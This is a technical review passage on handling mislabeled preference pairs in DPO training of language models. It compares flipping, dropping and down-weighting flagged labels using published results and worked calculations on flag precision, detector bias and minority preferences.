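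The length of training also matters. Luo and colleagues found almost no difference between the three older methods after one pass through the data. The mean win rate with swapped labels was 30.0% for DPO, 29.3% for cDPO and 30.4% for rDPO. rDPO's advantage of about five points appeared only in the second pass.

The optimizer probably explains this delay. At a margin of 0, where training starts, the three methods differ only in the overall size of the gradient. AdamW, the optimizer in this recipe, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels this difference. With β at 0.01, the margins stay small for a long time, so the methods begin to differ only once training has spread the margins out.

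Cho and colleagues' results are hard to use as evidence about rDPO because it isn't clear which method they ran under that name. They cite Chowdhury and colleagues when discussing earlier work on noisy labels, but in their list of baselines they cite Park and colleagues, who studied how to separate response length from quality in DPO. They also don't give an assumed noise rate. The 78.9% on HH-Golden practically rules out a rate of zero, which would have made rDPO identical to DPO, but the other possibilities remain open. Their figures therefore shouldn't count for or against the unbiased correction.

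### Gains without injected errors

If the newer methods worked only by correcting the swapped labels, their advantage over DPO would be near zero without swaps and would grow with the noise rate. Luo and colleagues' results fit this pattern only partly. The table subtracts DPO's win rate from that of each newer method, always against the same reference:

| Method | Passes | No swaps | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
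|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 1 | +10.7 | +11.2 | +10.1 | +6.2 |
| RW-DPO | 1 | +11.0 | +12.6 | +10.0 | +5.2 |
| PLC-DPO | 2 | +3.8 | +7.8 | +12.5 | +19.5 |
| RW-DPO | 2 | +2.8 | +7.5 | +12.0 | +20.6 |

After one pass, the newer methods' advantage was about as large with no labels swapped as with 10% or 20% swapped, and it was smallest at 30%, so correcting the injected errors can't explain it. After two passes, the advantage grew steadily with the noise rate, as one would expect if these methods keep the model from memorizing wrong labels.

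The second pass improved the models' accuracy at recognizing the better response when at most 10% of the labels were swapped, but reduced it when 30% were. At 30%, PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 32.6% after one pass to 54.0% after two, while its accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 64.1% to 61.0%. RW-DPO's win rate rose from 31.6% to 55.1%, while its accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.2%. If the main benefit at this noise rate came from learning the right labels, accuracy should have risen too.

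The models may have learned something else that raises their win rate with the judge, such as writing longer answers. Comparing answer lengths would be an easy check. Accuracy on pairs of existing responses is also an imperfect guide to how well a model writes. After two passes with swapped labels, cDPO had the highest accuracy of the five methods, at 66.2% on average, but the lowest win rate.

Regularization plausibly explains much of the gain when no labels were deliberately flipped. Cho and colleagues found on HH-RLHF that every method eventually made the language model worse, because the responses in the dataset were worse than those the model could already write. Models trained with PLC-DPO declined much later than the others. On such data, a method that learns less from each pair can do better even if all the labels are right.

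The original labels also contain natural errors, and correcting those could explain some of the gain on UltraFeedback. This doesn't explain the results on HH-Golden well, because the preferred responses there are deliberately better and few labels should be wrong. PLC-DPO still won 74.3% of the time on HH-Golden, and the method that Cho and colleagues call rDPO won 78.9%, so a large gain over DPO can occur where there is little noise to correct.

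Both papers use the same learning rate and β for all methods. This keeps the comparison simple, but the same settings may suit some losses better than others. After one pass on the original labels, PLC-DPO was almost as good as DPO after two, so it may just learn faster with these settings. Tuning the learning rate, β and the number of passes separately for DPO would show how much of the advantage remains.

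### What random swaps leave out

Random swaps don't depend on what the responses contain, so they don't teach the model a consistent wrong preference. Natural errors can teach one, as with the crowd workers who favored broken web links, and better averaging can't remove this kind of error. The simulations with feature-dependent errors give some idea of how much damage it does. rDPO also did poorly in Xu and colleagues' test, where errors depended on features such as response length.

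Random swaps also affect easy pairs as often as difficult ones. Swapping 30% of the labels mislabels 30% of the pairs in which one response is obviously better, and careful annotators would rarely make so many of these mistakes. Wrong labels are also easiest for a model to detect on easy pairs, so trials with random swaps probably exaggerate both the harm from errors and the benefit of correcting them. Liang and colleagues cite a finding that a 10% increase in the noise rate can lower DPO's win rate by 30%. In Luo and colleagues' trial, swapping 10% of the labels lowered it only from 50.0% to 45.9%, so the harm from even random errors varies a lot between experiments.

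A dataset with several human labels per pair would allow a more realistic test. Researchers could train on one annotator's labels and treat the majority label from the other annotators as correct. The errors would then be real human mistakes, though the majority could still share a bias.

To test how methods handle ambiguous pairs, which label swapping doesn't test, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with ties, pairs whose two responses had equal ratings, and ordered the responses in each tie at random. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 58.3% without ties, 59.7% with 10% ties and 68.5% with 30%. RE-PO, which doesn't treat ties separately, went from 46.8% to 51.6%.

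PLC-DPO was already 8.3 points above DPO before Cho and colleagues added ties, so the ties account for only about 10 points of its final 18.5-point lead. The test is also cleaner than real data, because equal ratings mark the ties exactly. But people might still clearly prefer one of two responses with the same rating, and pulling that pair's margin toward zero would remove a real preference.

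## When flipping beats down-weighting or dropping a pair

Flipping a mislabeled pair recovers the preference that dropping it would lose. But when the detector flags a correctly labeled pair by mistake, flipping makes the label wrong, which is worse than losing the pair. The choice therefore depends mainly on flag precision, the share of flagged pairs that are mislabeled. A simple calculation suggests that flipping needs a precision of about three quarters to beat dropping. Luo and colleagues measured a precision of at most one half on a language model.

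### How many flagged pairs have to be wrong

Let π be the flag precision (a share here, not the language model). Count +1 for each pair that trains the model toward the better response and −1 for each pair that trains it toward the worse one. The average per flagged pair is then

- w(1 − 2π) for keeping the pairs at weight w
- 0 for dropping them
- 2π − 1 for flipping them.

At a precision of 0.8, keeping the pairs at full weight gives −0.6 and flipping them gives +0.6. At 0.4, keeping gives +0.2 and flipping gives −0.2. By this count, flipping is better than keeping when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong and worse when fewer than half are, and dropping is never the best choice.

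The count leaves out noise. Two responses differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, so every pair also teaches the model some accidental associations. Suppose each pair adds the same amount of noise whether or not its label is right, and all N unflagged pairs have correct labels. How well the model learns the preference then depends on the square of the total signal, divided by the number of pairs. Dropping M flagged pairs leaves this value at N. Flipping them gives

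[N + M(2π − 1)]² / (N + M) ≈ N + M(4π − 3)

when M is small compared with N. Flipping therefore beats dropping only if π is above 3/4. Keeping the pairs gives about N + M(1 − 4π), so it beats dropping only if π is below 1/4. Between these values, the flagged pairs add more noise than signal at full weight, whichever order the developer uses.

A soft flip with a smaller weight can still extract some signal from flagged pairs. The best weight on the flipped order is 2π − 1, where π is the precision of the flags, and each pair is then worth (2π − 1)² of a correct one. At a precision of 0.6, a thousand flagged pairs are worth only 40 correct pairs, so dropping them loses very little, but at 0.9 they are worth 640.

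Ambiguous pairs make flipping less attractive because they add noise. Their order is arbitrary, so flipping them does no harm on average. Without ambiguous pairs, flipping is the better choice only if there are at least three mislabeled pairs for every correct one. If 30% of the flagged pairs are ambiguous, the required ratio rises to six to one, or 60% mislabeled and 10% correct.

If a wrong flip does k times as much harm as a right flip does good, even the simple count requires a precision above k / (1 + k), which is two thirds for k = 2. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, tuning on clean validation data mostly favored down-weighting, because reversing a few correct labels did more harm than reversing a wrong one did good.

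Flipping has less advantage over dropping when the developer corrects labels late in training. At a margin of −2, DPO pushes the model toward the recorded order with force 0.88. Dropping the pair removes that push, and flipping it also adds a push of 0.12 in the other direction, so dropping achieves 88% of the change that flipping would. If the developer instead cleans the data before training, every margin starts at 0 and both pushes are 0.5, so dropping achieves only half the change.

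### A worked example

Luo and colleagues' detector caught 30–31% of the labels they had swapped and flagged 11–13% of the others. On 10,000 pairs with a noise rate of 10%, a similar detector that catches 30% of the wrong labels and flags 12% of the correct ones would flag 300 wrong labels and 1,080 correct ones. Flipping all 1,380 would fix 300 labels and make 1,080 correct ones wrong, so the number of wrong labels would rise from 1,000 to 1,780. Dropping them would leave 700 wrong labels among 8,620 pairs, or 8.1%.

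| Noise rate | Flagged pairs | Flag precision | Wrong labels after flipping | Wrong share after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,380 | 22% | 1,780 | 8.1% |
| 20% | 1,560 | 38% | 2,360 | 16.6% |
| 30% | 1,740 | 52% | 2,940 | 25.4% |

Even at 30% noise, flipping 1,740 labels removes only 60 errors. The detector is equally good in every row, but its precision more than doubles as the noise rate rises because more labels are wrong.

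Flipping reduces the number of wrong labels only if the detector's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate exceeds (1 − ε) / ε, where ε is the noise rate. This detector's ratio is 30/12 = 2.5, which is enough when the noise rate is above 29%, but at 10% the ratio would have to exceed 9. Dropping has a much easier condition to meet, since it lowers the share of wrong labels whenever the detector flags wrong labels at a higher rate than correct ones.

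A lower share of wrong labels doesn't always make better training data, since dropping also leaves fewer pairs. The next table uses the same noise calculation as before to estimate how many correct pairs each version of the dataset is worth:

| Noise rate | Keep all | Half weight on flagged pairs | Drop | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,400 | 6,460 | 6,050 | 4,150 |
| 20% | 3,600 | 3,840 | 3,770 | 2,790 |
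| 30% | 1,600 | 1,870 | 2,000 | 1,700 |

At a noise rate of 10%, dropping is worse than doing nothing because nearly four fifths of the dropped labels were correct. Half weight is the safest choice here because it is best at 10% and 20% and close to the best at 30%. Flipping beats doing nothing only at 30%, where it is still worse than dropping. The estimates assume that all pairs are equally informative, but a detector may tend to flag pairs about unusual subjects that the rest of the data barely cover.

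A detector that catches 30% of the errors at a 10% noise rate can reach 75% precision only if it flags no more than about 100 of the 9,000 correct labels. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 12% to 1.1%.

### Limits on flag precision

Part of the problem is that a single label contains little information. Even given the exact true margin d, a model can't reliably detect a swapped label on a close pair. Luo and colleagues proved this for labels with a 50% chance of having been swapped.

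In most datasets far fewer than half of the labels are wrong, which makes precise flags harder to achieve. When a label contradicts a perfect model, the odds that it is mislabeled are [ε / (1 − ε)] · e^|d|. If the developer flags every such label, the precision at each true margin is:

| Size of the true margin | Precision at 10% noise | Precision at 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 54% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% |
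| 3 | 69% | 90% |
| 4 | 86% | 96% |

At a noise rate of 10%, even a perfect model reaches 75% precision only on pairs with a true margin above 3.3, where careful annotators choose the better response at least 96% of the time. Flipping is therefore most promising for slips on easy comparisons. Judged by GPT-4, the pairs with the most negative scores from Wang and colleagues' ensemble would meet the 75% standard, but pairs with scores near zero would not.

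Luo and colleagues also show that nobody can expect to find all the wrong labels. With one label per pair, finding them all is possible if every true margin is somewhat above log n, where n is the number of pairs. For 10,000 pairs, log n is 9.2, and at that margin an annotator would choose the worse response about once in 10,000 comparisons. If a fixed share of the pairs have modest margins and each label has a 50% chance of being swapped, any method's chance of finding every error falls to zero as the dataset grows. This limit applies only when each pair is labeled once, so more labels per pair would help.

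A trained language model does worse than a perfect one. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the share of flagged labels that they had swapped was 24% at a 10% noise rate, 40% at 20%, and 50% at 30%. These figures probably understate how many flagged labels were wrong, because UltraFeedback already contained natural errors. If a tenth of the original labels were wrong and the detector caught 30% of those too, the 24% would become roughly 45%, still well short of three quarters.

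More training may improve the flags. The precision of Luo and colleagues' flags ranged from 17% to 42% after one pass through the data and from 24% to 50% after two. But the one-pass run also used a lower cutoff for flagging pairs, which could account for some of the difference.

The choice of loss also affects how accurately mislabeled pairs are flagged. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on TL;DR and examined the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. With DPO's loss, about 34% of these were pairs whose labels they had changed. With the loss from their own method, ROPO, which drops these pairs, the share was 60%. They had changed either 20% or 40% of all labels, so DPO's 34% was at best 1.7 times what random flagging would have achieved. At 60% precision, flipping would correct more labels than it corrupted, but that precision is not high enough to justify flipping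 once the calculation accounts for noise.

### Comparisons of flipping and dropping

Yeh and Li provide the most direct comparison of removal and flipping because they applied both with the same detectors. They used five detectors on four datasets, which gives 20 matched comparisons. Removing the suspected pairs gave a higher share of wins and ties against the untreated model in 14 comparisons, flipping gave a higher share in five, and the two were equal in one. Removal gave the higher average reward in 16 comparisons and flipping in four.

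Flipping did relatively well with the detector that required all six outside reward models to reject a label. By win-tie rate, it beat removal on two datasets, lost on one and tied on the other. By average reward, each treatment did better on two datasets. On HH-RLHF, flipping these pairs raised the average reward from 6.00 to 6.84, while removing them raised it to 6.28. When the detector required only a majority of the six, removal beat flipping on all four datasets by both measures. This difference fits the precision rule, provided that unanimous flags are more often right. The evidence is weak, however, because the unanimous detector's results on PKU-SafeRLHF were erratic.

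Another of their detectors measured how much the prompt helped a language model predict each response, and flagged pairs by how much this differed between the two responses. It wasn't designed to find wrong labels, and its score gives no reason to think that most of the flagged labels are reversed. On every dataset, removing the flagged pairs gave a win-tie rate 4 to 17.5 points higher than flipping them.

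#### The case for reversal in PLC-DPO

Cho and colleagues argue that dropping a flipped pair wastes a useful signal. To support this, they removed parts of PLC-DPO one at a time and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, without swapping any labels. These are the average win rates against DPO on four benchmarks:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.97 |
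| No tie state | 57.56 |
| Lower weight on uncertain pairs, no reversal | 53.42 |
| No flip state | 51.62 |
| No warm-up or confidence gate | 48.93 |

The full method is 7.35 points ahead of the version without a flip state, but this mostly compares flipping with keeping the suspected labels, not with dropping or down-weighting them. Without the flip state, most of the weight on a strongly contradicted pair moves to the tie state, whose loss is log(1 + e^|m|). When the margin m is negative, this equals the DPO loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), so the suspected pair still pushes the model toward its recorded order at full strength until the margin reaches zero.

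The reweighting version isn't a clean test of down-weighting either. Cho and colleagues say it gives less weight to uncertain examples. If a pair is uncertain when no state clearly dominates, as in the rest of PLC-DPO, then a pair whose label the model firmly contradicts would count as certain. It would keep most of its weight, even though it is the kind of pair that most needs down-weighting. The table also has no version that drops the suspected pairs.

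Cho and colleagues chose the four benchmarks because the trend was clearest on them. Across all seven benchmarks, the full method averaged 54.2% with this model, and it lost to DPO on MT-Bench and HH-RLHF. They trained each version only once, and one of the four benchmarks, Vicuna, has only 80 questions. Without Vicuna, the full method still leads the reweighting version by 56.3% to 51.9%.

Stronger correction also did better in a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Win rates were about 55% when the corrected loss was capped at between 25% and 70% of the mix, and 62.4% when it was capped at 95%. These results suggest that something about the reversed updates helps. But because no labels were swapped, they don't show whether the benefit comes from correcting errors or from restraining the model in some other way.

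Luo and colleagues' measurements raise the same doubt. They calculated how much of PLC-DPO's total correction went to pairs whose labels had been swapped. At noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, those pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of the correction, as they would if it were placed at random. Yet PLC-DPO's win rate didn't fall as the noise rate rose. If its corrections really were placed no better than at random, its success must have come from something else.

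The measurement may be unfair to PLC-DPO. Luo and colleagues recomputed its weights from the final model, which could have memorized many wrong labels over two training passes, but for their own RW-DPO they used weights computed during the second pass. Cho and colleagues' flip weights did separate swapped pairs from the others fairly well.

#### The case for dropping and down-weighting

RW-DPO matched PLC-DPO's overall win rate without flipping any labels. At noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, between 26% and 51% of its total correction applied to swapped pairs. The correction removed only 3% to 5% of the average pair's weight.

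In their simulations with clear-cut errors, Luo and colleagues could compare dropping and flipping when flags were much more precise. They varied how large a pair's true margin had to be before its label could be wrong, and the table gives the resulting angle errors. "Trimming" drops the pairs that fit worst. The tuned version of RW-DPO mostly down-weights, and another setting allows full reversals:

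| Errors only at true margins of at least | Trimming | RW-DPO, tuned | RW-DPO, reversal allowed | Share of errors reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.4° | 6.4° | 6.4° | 27% |
| 2.5 | 6.2° | 6.1° | 6.5° | 37% |
| 3.5 | 5.4° | 5.3° | 5.1° | 56% |
| 4.5 | 5.0° | 5.0° | 4.7° | 85% |

Flipping is the best method when the errors are obvious, but it improves on trimming by only about 0.3°, even though 98–99% of the labels it flipped were wrong. At a threshold of 3.5, DPO has an angle of 8.6° on the noisy labels and 4.5° on correct labels. Trimming removes about three quarters of that 4.1° gap, and flipping removes about 85%. Since only 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong, flipping them could recover little extra information.

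Dropping pairs can do serious damage when there are no labeling errors. In another of the simulations, trimming had a relative error of 0.722 with correct labels, compared with 0.162 for DPO and 0.178 for RW-DPO. Trimming removes genuine choices of the lower-scoring response, so the model learns margins that are much too large. This doesn't affect how it ranks responses.

Liang and colleagues' experiments separate down-weighting from dropping. ROPO's loss pushes less on labels that the model strongly contradicts. With their settings, the push is about 1.0 at a margin of 0, 0.59 at −2 and 0.27 at −5, whereas DPO's push rises from 0.50 to 0.99. ROPO then drops the fifth of the pairs with the highest loss and generates new responses for their prompts. With Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, the win rates on AlpacaEval were:

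| Version | No labels changed | 20% changed | 40% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Also dropping pairs | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Also adding new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

At 40%, the new loss improved the win rate by 3.7 points, and dropping pairs added another 1.7. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 88% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the second gain could easily be chance. The new responses made no clear difference at 40%, so ROPO's robustness there didn't depend on new data. Liang and colleagues added the new responses because dropping a pair also loses its prompt. In their example, a prompt meant to teach a model not to discriminate between occupations could disappear from the dataset because of one wrong label.

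Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues combined dropping and relabeling in *RLTHF*. They trained a reward model on a quarter of the dataset, leaving out suspicious pairs, and paid for human labels on well-chosen pairs from that quarter. These human-labeled pairs made up 6% or 7% of the whole dataset. They then used the reward model to label all the pairs. Models trained with DPO on these labels had win rates of 58.1% on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on TL;DR, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% for models trained on the fully human-labeled data.

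They attribute the advantage to training the reward model on cleaner data. Leaving out more pairs helped most in the first round, when many labels were wrong, and less in later rounds, when coverage mattered more. A developer can therefore drop doubtful pairs from the detector's training data but still relabel them and use them to train the language model.

### Whether there is a true order to restore

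Flipping assumes that one order is right and the other wrong. MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgments per pair, suggests that this often isn't so. Cho and colleagues divided 10,461 of its pairs by how the annotators voted. The annotators were unanimous on 4,413 pairs (42%) and split on 4,774 (46%). On the remaining 1,274, most of them called a tie. Some split votes surely include careless answers, but few people would call nearly half of a dataset mislabeled.

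Detectors also flag ties as errors. Cho and colleagues trained a model with PLC-DPO on the original UltraFeedback and tested it on pairs whose two responses had exactly equal ratings. The average flip weight rose from 0.127 on ordinary pairs to 0.194 on these ties, while the tie weight, which should have risen most, rose only from 0.084 to 0.094. The flip weight also distinguished ties from ordinary pairs better than the tie weight did, with an AUROC of 0.659 against 0.619.

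Flipping a tie whose order is random makes no difference on average, but the developer may count it as a corrected error and overestimate the detector's precision. When people relabel a sample of flagged pairs to measure precision, they should be able to answer "about equal". If they have to choose, half of the ties will look like confirmed errors. For example, if 40% of the flagged pairs are ties, 30% are mislabeled and 30% are correct, the measured precision would be 50% instead of 30%.

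### When the detector and the learner make the same mistakes

False alarms partly cancel out when they are random, but not when they follow the learner's bias. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which the shorter answer is better, and 700 of them are labeled correctly. A detector that favors long answers wrongly flags 250 of these 700. Dropping them leaves 450 labels for the shorter answer and 300 for the longer one, so a model trained on the data still learns the right preference. Flipping them leaves 450 for the shorter answer and 550 for the longer one, so the model learns to prefer the longer answer. In this example, 200 wrong flips cancel the correct majority, compared with 400 wrong removals.

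Length is a realistic example. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two kinds of reward model on the results. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. The paper appears to measure correlation differently for the two figures, so the size of the increase is uncertain. With half the labels swapped, they contain no information about quality, but the scores still depended on length.

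A reward model trained on noisy labels may therefore be least reliable when the developer most needs it. Its margins also shrink as noise increases, so a detector with a fixed cutoff would flag fewer pairs. In the same experiments, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average margin of DeBERTa, a small text model, and swapping about 33% halved that of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

The overlap is most direct when the language model itself is the detector, and training on its own judgments can strengthen its errors. An outside detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. One simple check is to compare response lengths before and after flipping. If the flipped winners are much longer than their losers, while unflagged winners aren't, the detector is probably biased toward longer responses.

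### The objection that flipping erases minority preferences

An annotator who disagrees with most people may not have made a mistake. Suppose 70% of people prefer a detailed answer and 30% prefer a short one. A good reward model predicts the majority's choice, so it gives a negative margin to every label from the other 30%. Flipping those labels produces a dataset in which everyone prefers the detailed answer. It also records the opposite of what those annotators chose, which seems worse than dropping their labels.

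The noise model can't distinguish real disagreement from accidental label swaps. If a share ε of annotators hold the opposite preference on every question, the recorded order has the same probability as when everyone agrees and a share ε of the labels are swapped by accident. Without a record of who labeled each pair, a consistent minority of 10% therefore looks the same as a noise rate of 10%.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They prove that the noise-tolerant part of ROPO's loss, used alone, would make the model certain of whatever the majority prefers, however small the majority. They keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer preferences might help avoid discrimination against minorities, but in their main setting the noise-tolerant part has 14 times the weight of the DPO loss. Setting the average gradient of the combined loss to zero shows that a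 60% preference becomes about 88%, and a 70% preference about 95%, before ROPO drops any pairs.

Ordinary DPO already favors the majority, and a single model arguably has to favor somebody, but flipping and similar treatments can remove nearly all that remains of the minority's view. With β at 0.1, a 60% preference makes the majority's response about 58 times more likely, relative to the minority's, than it is in the reference model. With an 88% preference, the factor is about 700 million.

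Dropping, down-weighting and the unbiased correction also assume that some of the dissent is error, and they too raise the recorded majority preference, so this is not a reason to prefer dropping. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators choose one response and the developer treats half of the 20 dissenting labels as errors. Flipping those 10 raises the recorded preference from 80% to 90%. Dropping them raises it to 89%, as does giving all 20 half weight. The unbiased correction, with an assumed noise rate of 10%, raises it to 87.5%.

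A stricter cutoff protects larger minorities. If a model has learned that people split 80 to 20, the dissenting labels have a margin of −1.39, and a developer who flips only below −3 would not flip them. The cutoff doesn't protect a minority of 4%, whose labels would have a margin of about −3.2. It also fails when the model hasn't learned the split, for example because the dissenters care about one subject and the rest of the data point the other way.

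It is better to collect information that distinguishes dissent from error. Developers can ask the same annotator again after some time, because people usually repeat a preference but seldom repeat a misclick. They can also record annotator identities to check whether the flagged labels come from a few people who are consistent with each other. Those people could still share a misunderstanding of the instructions, so somebody has to read their answers. If they used the rating scale backwards, nearly all their labels are reversed, and flipping them is clearly right.
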